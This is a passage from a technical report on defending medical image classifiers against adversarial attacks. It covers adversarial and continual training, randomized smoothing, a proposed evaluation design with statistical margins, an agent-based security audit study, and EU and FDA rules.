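| Random noise and clean | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

The average rose by three points at most. The gains against warps were much larger, and the largest came from comparing the clean image with a randomly noisy one, which doesn't require an attack. But an attacker who could choose among the twelve attacks would still have caused every network to fail on more than 90% of images. The warp attack ran for only 20 steps, so a longer one might find more errors.

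### Retraining when a new attack appears

Dai and colleagues mainly intended the penalty for models that developers update over time. In continual training, developers first train the model against one known attack, then fine-tune it briefly when another appears. This works only if someone notices the new attack and can reproduce it, and if the model can stay exposed until the update is ready. A hospital would also need to check the model on ordinary patients after each update.

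Fine-tuning can undo earlier training. A network trained on $L_2$ attacks withstood them 69.7% of the time, but this fell to 45.5% after ten epochs of fine-tuning on warps alone. When the penalty was used in both stages, the rate fell from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalised network also withstood 70.9% of recolouring attacks, which it had not yet trained on, compared with at most 51.1% for networks without the penalty. However, fine-tuning on warps reduced its accuracy against the 8/255 pixel attack, which it had also not yet trained on, from 34.0% to 21.4%.

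After four attacks, the best continual method fine-tuned on the most damaging attack for each image, without the penalty. It reached 36.0% accuracy against an attacker who could use any of the four, and training took about 27 hours. The best version with the penalty reached 34.9% in about the same time. Worst-case training from scratch reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, while picking one attack at random for each batch reached 30.8% in only 13 hours. On the two other datasets that Dai and colleagues tried, training from scratch beat continual training. Random choice isn't reliably good. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, it gave 0.7% accuracy against any of the four attacks, compared with 21.4% for worst-case training.

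The conflict that Tramèr and Boneh described in 2019 persists. *Generalist++* (2025) tries to reduce it by training separate networks on clean images and on each kind of attack, then merging their weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still finds lower accuracy under attack when training covers three measures of pixel change, although more training images help. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026), the gains from all existing approaches, including training on several attacks and new training losses, "remain limited".

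### Combining attacks with changes in contrast

Most of these methods have been tried only on everyday photographs. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested a related idea, RTDA, on medical images. It trains on PGD attacks and on images with altered contrast, using the loss

$$L(\theta, x^*, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p(x),\, p(g(x)),\, p(x^*)\big)$$

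where $g(x)$ is the film with altered contrast. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averages the three sets of predicted probabilities and measures how far each is from that average. It is zero when the model gives the same answer for the clean, altered and attacked films.

The study trained five models per method on each of three datasets: 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms, and 3,119 frames from 195 lung ultrasound videos. Training attacks took seven steps and test attacks took 20.

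- On X-rays, RTDA was more accurate under strong attacks than the other methods that used altered contrast. Ordinary PGD training beat it by 3 to 5 points.
- On mammograms, RTDA beat every other method up to ε = 8, while ordinary PGD training was mostly within 5 points of no defence.
- On ultrasound, RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy at the strongest attack, where a similar method fell to about 30%. It never beat ordinary PGD training and lost some accuracy on clean images.

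The mammogram result is the most striking, because training used ε = 0.15. The paper doesn't state how it measured ε. If ε is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, then 0.15 spread evenly is about 0.04 of a grey level per pixel, and 8 is about two grey levels. The undefended network also stayed above 50% accuracy until ε = 5, which Martínez-Martínez and colleagues attribute to the high resolution of the images. A weak attack would also explain it, and they ran no other attack that could show which explanation is right.

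RTDA also handled high-contrast films well, but its training included such films. The study therefore supports RTDA as a possible remedy when a model fails a regenerated test, or when scanners have known differences in contrast. The study doesn't test whether RTDA helps against a kind of attack left out of training.

### Clean accuracy and small datasets

Adversarial training often makes a model worse on ordinary patients, and sometimes the loss outweighs the benefit. On the two-class retinal task, Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 71.3% accuracy on clean images without a defence and 58.8% after PGD training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the figures were 0% and 42.1%. If a share $s$ of all images is attacked, the hardened model makes fewer errors only when

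$$42.1\,s > 12.5\,(1-s)$$

which means that attackers would have to alter more than 23% of the images. A hospital might still prefer the hardened model if it considers fraud worse than an ordinary mistake, but it would be paying for that protection with many more ordinary mistakes.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce performance on clean images. On a sample of 10,000 clean chest X-rays, the undefended model had an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.714 after PGD training with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 0.736 with a limit of 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the model trained at 4/255 had an AUC of 0.517, only slightly below the 0.531 of the model trained at 8/255. Developers should therefore try a smaller limit before they give up on adversarial training.

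In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) changed the network instead. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature according to its average and spread. These values differ between clean and attacked films, so Han and colleagues gave each kind of film its own normalization layers and shared all the other weights.

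Ordinary adversarial training markedly lowered AUC on clean images for 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 lung CT patches, but lowered it less for 191,027 chest X-rays. With separate normalization, AUC did not differ significantly from that of an undefended network on any of the three datasets. When the X-ray training set was cut to 10% or 1% of its size, most diagnoses got worse. Pneumonia remained a problem even with the full set, probably because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed it. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the adversarially trained model came close to the undefended one but was slightly worse for some findings, including an enlarged heart.

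"No significant difference" is a weak claim here, because the main X-ray test had only 202 films and the study used a strict significance threshold of p < 0.001. A larger problem is that the study measured accuracy on unaltered films with the clean normalization layers and robustness with the adversarial ones. A hospital won't know which films an attacker has altered, and if it runs every film through one set of layers, the result measured with the other set doesn't apply.

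Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried separate normalization on their kidney-cancer slides and found no added benefit. On clean slides, the undefended ResNet had an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.954 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.946 with separate normalization. Separate normalization didn't improve results under PGD either. They didn't investigate why, but ordinary adversarial training had lowered clean AUC by only 0.006, so there was almost nothing to recover. The method is meant to protect clean accuracy, and there is no strong reason to expect it to add robustness.

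### Randomized smoothing

None of these training methods guarantees anything about an attack that nobody has run. Randomized smoothing does, within a fixed limit. It makes many copies of a film, adds different random noise to each, and returns the diagnosis that the model gives most often. If each pixel's noise has standard deviation σ and a two-class model gives the leading answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, no alteration with a Euclidean length below

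$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A small alteration only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of them would have been possible before the attack too, and the vote can't swing far. In practice the developer estimates $p$ from a sample of copies and uses a cautious lower bound, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

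With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 film by one grey level has a length of 0.88, so the certificate doesn't cover even that. It also doesn't cover shifting the film sideways by one pixel, which changed a single pixel at the edge of a rib by 160 grey levels, a length of 0.63 on its own. The certificate covers every attack algorithm that stays inside the radius, but it gives no guarantee when brightening, warping or redrawing changes a film by more than that.

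More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the film. At σ = 0.25, the typical noise is 64 grey levels per pixel, which could hide the faint edge of a collapsed lung. The random noise that protected one of the medical image tokenizers also hides detail, and it has no certificate without this calculation. Dong and colleagues describe a medical version, MedRDF, that removes noise from each copy before the vote, so a hospital can add it to a model without retraining.

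A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose heavy noise leads a model to answer "no finding" for every film. The model gives the same answer for all the noisy copies of a film, so every film gets the largest radius that the sample allows. If half the patients have a pneumothorax, the model has a certification rate of 100% but an accuracy of only 50%. It is therefore better to ask for certified accuracy, the share of films that the model both reads correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

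## Designing an evaluation that would settle the question

Rivas and Frank's experiment on census records comes closest to directly comparing stored and fresh attacks in training, but it tested the models only on regenerated attacks. Medical imaging has no equivalent. All 16 chest X-ray studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed used a single collection of films, and only two considered a strong defence. An imaging group could run such a comparison with public data and a few weeks of computing.

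### Four versions of one network

The group trains an undefended network on clean images, attacks it with ten-step PGD and stores the results. It then continues training from those weights in four different ways. The table counts passes per image, as in the earlier comparison of training compute.

| Version | Adversarial images in training | Passes for 100 epochs | Epochs for 1,200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
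| Clean | None | 100 | 1,200 |
| Fixed set | Stored, from the undefended network | 210 | 595 |
| Rounds | Rebuilt every ten epochs | 300 | 400 |
| On the fly | New at every update | 1,200 | 100 |

The group needs to compare on-the-fly training with the fixed set at equal epochs and at equal computation. With equal epochs, on-the-fly training uses nearly six times as much computation, so a better result might come from the extra computation. With equal computation, the fixed-set version goes through the data nearly six times as often, which gives it more time to memorise one altered copy of each film. If on-the-fly training does better in both comparisons, neither extra computation nor memorisation is enough to explain the result. If it does better only with equal epochs, a developer with a small budget might reasonably store the attacks.

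The clean version is a control, because some of the stored attacks will fail on any network whose weights have changed. A second clean network, trained from a different random initialization, would show how large this effect can get.

Everything else should stay the same, including the limit, the share of adversarial images and the number of tuning attempts. The rounds version should keep its old images, because discarding them can let an old fault return. All four versions should also use the same rule for when to stop training. Clean validation accuracy is a bad basis for that rule, since Rivas and Frank's most fragile neural network scored highest on it. It would be safer to use the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under a regenerated attack, both measured on validation patients.

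Testing three modalities, such as chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, would show whether the result depends on the kind of image. With five random seeds for each, the whole experiment would require about as much computation as 830 ordinary training runs. If an ordinary run takes three hours on one graphics processor, eight processors would finish the training in about 13 days.

### Holding out whole families of attack

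The evaluation then runs all four tests on each of the four versions, using images from patients who were not in any version's training data. The stored and regenerated tests use PGD. For the new-method test, a reasonable minimum is FAB, Square and attacks transferred from a separately hardened network. The new-type attacks depend on the modality. Smooth brightness changes and small warps suit X-rays, while changes to selected frequencies suit tissue slides.

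A developer who tunes a defence on two-pixel warps and tests it on four-pixel warps has held out only a different strength of the same kind of attack. To hold out warping entirely, the developer has to keep warps of every strength out of training, tuning and the choice of the final model. The easiest way to enforce this is to have a second team write and run the held-out attacks.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends something similar for patient data. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it asks developers to keep test data isolated from development and to set criteria for success and failure in advance. Setting criteria in advance matters at least as much for attacks, because an evaluator can choose among so many settings.

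The group should therefore publish its attacks, limits and pass marks before it trains anything. On-the-fly training might count as better than training on a fixed set if its accuracy under the worst attack within the limit is at least ten points higher and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. A hospital choosing a model would need different pass marks, such as a minimum sensitivity under attack and a maximum loss of sensitivity on ordinary patients.

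The plan should also cover attacks that turn out to be weak. If PGD leaves the undefended network with 60% accuracy at 4/255, the attack is probably faulty, and its results on the hardened versions mean little. The plan should let the group strengthen an attack if it does so for every version, but not weaken or drop one. The same rule should apply when the results show signs of gradient masking.

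### Patients, pixels and diseases

The group should split the data by patient, because splitting by image can put chest X-rays from the same patient in both the training and test sets. The FDA draft also says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The group should run every attack on patients from both the development sites and the new sites. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the site.

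A limit such as 4/255 means little unless readers know what range of values the scale covers. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, and software maps a chosen window of those units to grey levels. A limit of 4/255 is about 24 units on a lung window 1,500 units wide, but about 6 on a soft-tissue window 400 units wide. Rescaling inside the software also changes what a limit means. Curl and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and on that scale a limit of 8/255 is four grey levels instead of eight. The group should state every limit in the units of the original file.

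Most studies shrink a film to about 224 by 224 pixels and attack the small copy, but an attacker has to submit the full-size file. The attack should therefore alter the original and include the shrinking step when it computes gradients. The group should then save the altered file and score the reloaded version, since rounding can erase a very small alteration. A Euclidean limit set at one resolution also can't be reused at another, because changing every pixel by one grey level has a length of 0.88 at 224 by 224 pixels and 8.0 at 2,048 by 2,048.

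Many chest films show several diseases at once, and the choice of score can change which model looks most robust. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked networks trained on different collections and measured what share of the top-ranked true labels stayed among the top-ranked predictions. The network trained on NIH films did best when they counted only the top label, at about 15%, but a network trained on three collections did best when they counted the top three, at about 36%.

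Another attack pushed the prediction towards diseases that rarely occur together with the original one, and it cut the NIH network's top-label accuracy from 13.8% to 2.7%. An attack that counts any wrong answer as a success can therefore understate what a more purposeful attacker could do. The group should choose the diseases that matter most, attack each one in both directions, and report the results for each disease separately, because an average over 14 labels could hide a complete failure on pneumothorax.

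The group should report sensitivity and specificity alongside AUC, because an attack that lowers every score equally leaves AUC unchanged. They should set each version's cut-off on clean validation films, for example where specificity is 90%, and keep it fixed under attack. A hospital can't choose a new cut-off for attacked films, because it doesn't know which films they are. They should also design the attack to push scores across that same cut-off. If the clinic flags every film that scores above 0.2, it will still flag a diseased film that an attack lowers from 0.9 to 0.4, but a standard two-class evaluation with a cut-off of 0.5 would count the attack as a success.

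Clinicians should also read the images altered by new types of attack, since an alteration can change the correct reading, as some did in Pal and colleagues' study. At least three radiologists should read a random mixture of altered and original images without knowing which are which. They should read some of the originals twice, a few weeks apart, to show how often their readings change without any attack. In its draft, the FDA asks for similar information when clinicians' readings serve as the reference standard, including how much readings vary between readers and when the same reader repeats them.

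To save time, the radiologists could read only a sample of the apparent successes and their originals. The group could then reduce the success rate by the share of readings that changed.

### Counting the images that survive

Suppose 820 of 1,000 images survive attack A, 800 survive attack B and 700 survive both. Robust accuracy is then 70%, not the average of 81%. The separate totals alone are consistent with any robust accuracy from 62%, if no image fell to both attacks, to 80%, if every image that fell to A also fell to B. The group therefore has to keep each attack's result for each image.

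For a success rate $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 7% success rate on 450 images, about what PGD achieved on the hardened ResNet in the kidney-cancer study, has a margin of about ±2.4 points. When no attack succeeds, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, and the highest rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence is instead the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. No successes in 128 images, the size of each test set in the tokenizer study, is consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 images with no successes.

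These margins assume that the images are independent, but a model that fails on one image from a patient is more likely to fail on that patient's other images. If the 450 kidney tiles came evenly from 249 patients, and the results for two tiles from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would grow from ±2.4 to about ±2.8 points. A bootstrap can account for this correlation without a guess at its size. The group draws whole patients at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times.

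Testing two versions of a model on the same patients measures the difference between them more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. In an invented example with 1,000 patients and one film each, the on-the-fly version withstands the attack on 600 films and the fixed-set version on 560. These totals include 90 films on which only the on-the-fly version withstands the attack and 50 on which only the fixed-set version does. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±2.3. Treating the results as if they came from separate groups of patients would widen the margin to ±4.3, and the analysis would find no clear difference.

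More test images can't reduce the variation between training runs with different seeds. If accuracy under attack varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over three seeds has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. With five seeds, it is about ±5 points.

Four versions, four tests and three modalities give 48 results. If the training methods made no difference, two or three would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The group should therefore name one main comparison in advance. The best candidate is fixed-set training versus on-the-fly training, scored by how many images the model still gets right under both the regenerated and the new-method attacks.

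### A measure of transfer

A single ratio can summarise how much of a gain on stored images carries over to a new test. Let $A(H)$ be the hardened model's accuracy and $A(U)$ the undefended model's accuracy on the same test. Then

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{new}}(H) - A_{\text{new}}(U)}{A_{\text{stored}}(H) - A_{\text{stored}}(U)}$$

If the stored gain is positive, $T = 1$ means the whole gain carried over, $T = 0$ means none of it did, and a negative $T$ means hardening made the model worse on the new test. The figures in the next table are all invented and show accuracy in percent, with $T$ in brackets.

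| Invented model | Stored | Regenerated | New-method | New-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| P | 75 | 12 (0.10) | 8 (0.06) | 21 (0.01) |
| Q | 70 | 55 (0.77) | 50 (0.71) | 26 (0.09) |
| R | 65 | 60 (0.92) | 12 (0.13) | 20 (0.00) |

Model P has mostly learned to handle the stored images, and its developer should switch to newly generated attacks. Model Q is more robust within the limit, but almost none of that robustness extends to new types of alteration. Model R looks better than Q on the regenerated test, yet another method finds errors on 88% of images. Model R's gradients may be misleading the training attack, or that attack may be too weak.

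Digit networks trained on FGSM are a real example of pattern R. Goodfellow and colleagues' results give a $T$ of 1.02 on regenerated images, but similar networks had no robustness against PGD.

A useless model can also have a high ratio. If hardening raises accuracy from 5% to 15% on stored images and from 5% to 14% on regenerated ones, $T$ is 0.9, but the model still misreads 86% of the regenerated attack images. Two equally robust models can also have very different ratios. If both rise from 5% to 45% on the regenerated test, but one rises from 5% to 85% on the stored test and the other from 5% to 55%, their ratios are 0.5 and 0.8. The difference comes entirely from the stored test, which is the easier of the two.

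The ratio $T$ becomes unstable when the stored gain is small. A stored gain of 3 points with a margin of ±3 could produce almost any value, so the group might calculate $T$ only when the stored gain is clearly above 10 points. If both gains are negative, $T$ is positive even though hardening made the model worse on both tests.

A weak new attack also lowers the ratio, because it leaves little accuracy for the defence to recover. If the undefended model keeps 80% accuracy under the attack, even a perfect defence can add only 20 points. With a stored gain of 70 points, $T$ can't exceed 0.29. For these reasons, the group should report every ratio with its four accuracies and an interval from the patient bootstrap.

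### Measuring more than the success rate

In an April 2026 study, Curl and colleagues proposed judging attacks by more than their success rate. They recorded the Euclidean size of each alteration and two similarity scores, PSNR and SSIM, across 3,500 combinations of dataset, limit, attack, source network and target network. Success rate barely correlated with any of the three, and they concluded that it is inadequate on its own.

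The conclusion is sensible, but those correlations support it only weakly. Success rates were already high at the smallest limit, probably because the networks had no medical training. For attacks transferred between convolutional networks, the average stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255. A rate that hardly changes with the limit can't correlate much with the size of the alteration. Including a limit of zero would have shown how many of the errors would have occurred without an attack.

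The group also doesn't need all three extra measures. For images with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

so, for images of one size, PSNR is the Euclidean size of the alteration on another scale. The study's rank correlation between the two is −1.0000. One measure of size, one similarity score and the radiologists' readings would be enough.

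The study's grid, in which each network serves as both a source and a target of attacks, is the more useful part to copy. Transferred attacks succeeded about 82% of the time against Inception-v3, the easiest convolutional target, and about 73% of the time against ResNet-50. Curl and colleagues transferred attacks only within each family of networks, so the new evaluation should add transfers between convolutional networks and transformers. It should also include hardened networks as sources.

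### AI agents as testers

Writing these attacks takes expertise that many hospitals lack, but AI agents could do much of the programming. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three language models a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four checks. Each agent had to write the code, run it and report a combined security score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o in 11. In one failed run, GPT-4o calculated the four components correctly but combined them into a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. Claude audited all six of the study's clinical models in about 25 minutes.

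Eniolade graded the agents on how closely their numbers matched a reference solution, so an agent could get full marks for a weak audit, and parts of this audit were weak. The clinical models used tables of patient measurements instead of images. The hardened models were collections of decision trees, both trained and tested on FGSM attacks. Because trees have no useful gradients, the attack used those of a logistic regression, a much simpler model.

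Both hardened models got a perfect mark for resisting FGSM, which makes up 35 of the 100 points. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't distinguish real resistance from a substitute that pointed the attack in the wrong direction. The hardened breast-cancer model scored 90.4, in the "production" band. With no real resistance to FGSM, it would have scored 55.4, or "not recommended".

The audit also shows what can go wrong when an attack's limit isn't scaled to the data. On the breast-cancer data, FGSM could change every measurement by 0.15 in raw units, which is more than the typical smoothness of a cell nucleus (about 0.1) but tiny compared with a typical area (several hundred). The undefended model scored 0.004 out of 1 on this attack but 0.974 on another, which moves one patient's measurements towards those of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The second attack could move them a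 distance of only 5 in raw units, so it usually stopped before the model's answer changed.

With better instructions, agents could be very useful for writing the held-out attacks. Several agents could each write an attack without seeing the others' work, and the evaluators could keep the most damaging valid result for each image. A short program can check that an altered image stays within the pixel limit and that the model gets it wrong, so a successful attack counts no matter who wrote it. A failed attack still proves little, and the evaluators should first check that each agent's attack defeats the undefended network.

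### What regulators ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor current US guidance requires developers to rerun attacks on a medical model after hardening it. Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need outside assessment. Its text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" but doesn't specify an attack or a pass mark. The duties apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment set this date and limits some of the Act's requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection, with details due by 2 August 2027. In the United States, the FDA suggests in draft guidance that developers consider adversarial training against inputs crafted to deceive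 a model, and asks them to report how they manage any loss of accuracy. The minimum tests listed in the draft are malformed-input and penetration testing, and its cybersecurity section doesn't mention regenerating attacks. The recommendations are nonbinding, and in October 2026 the FDA made finalising the draft a priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
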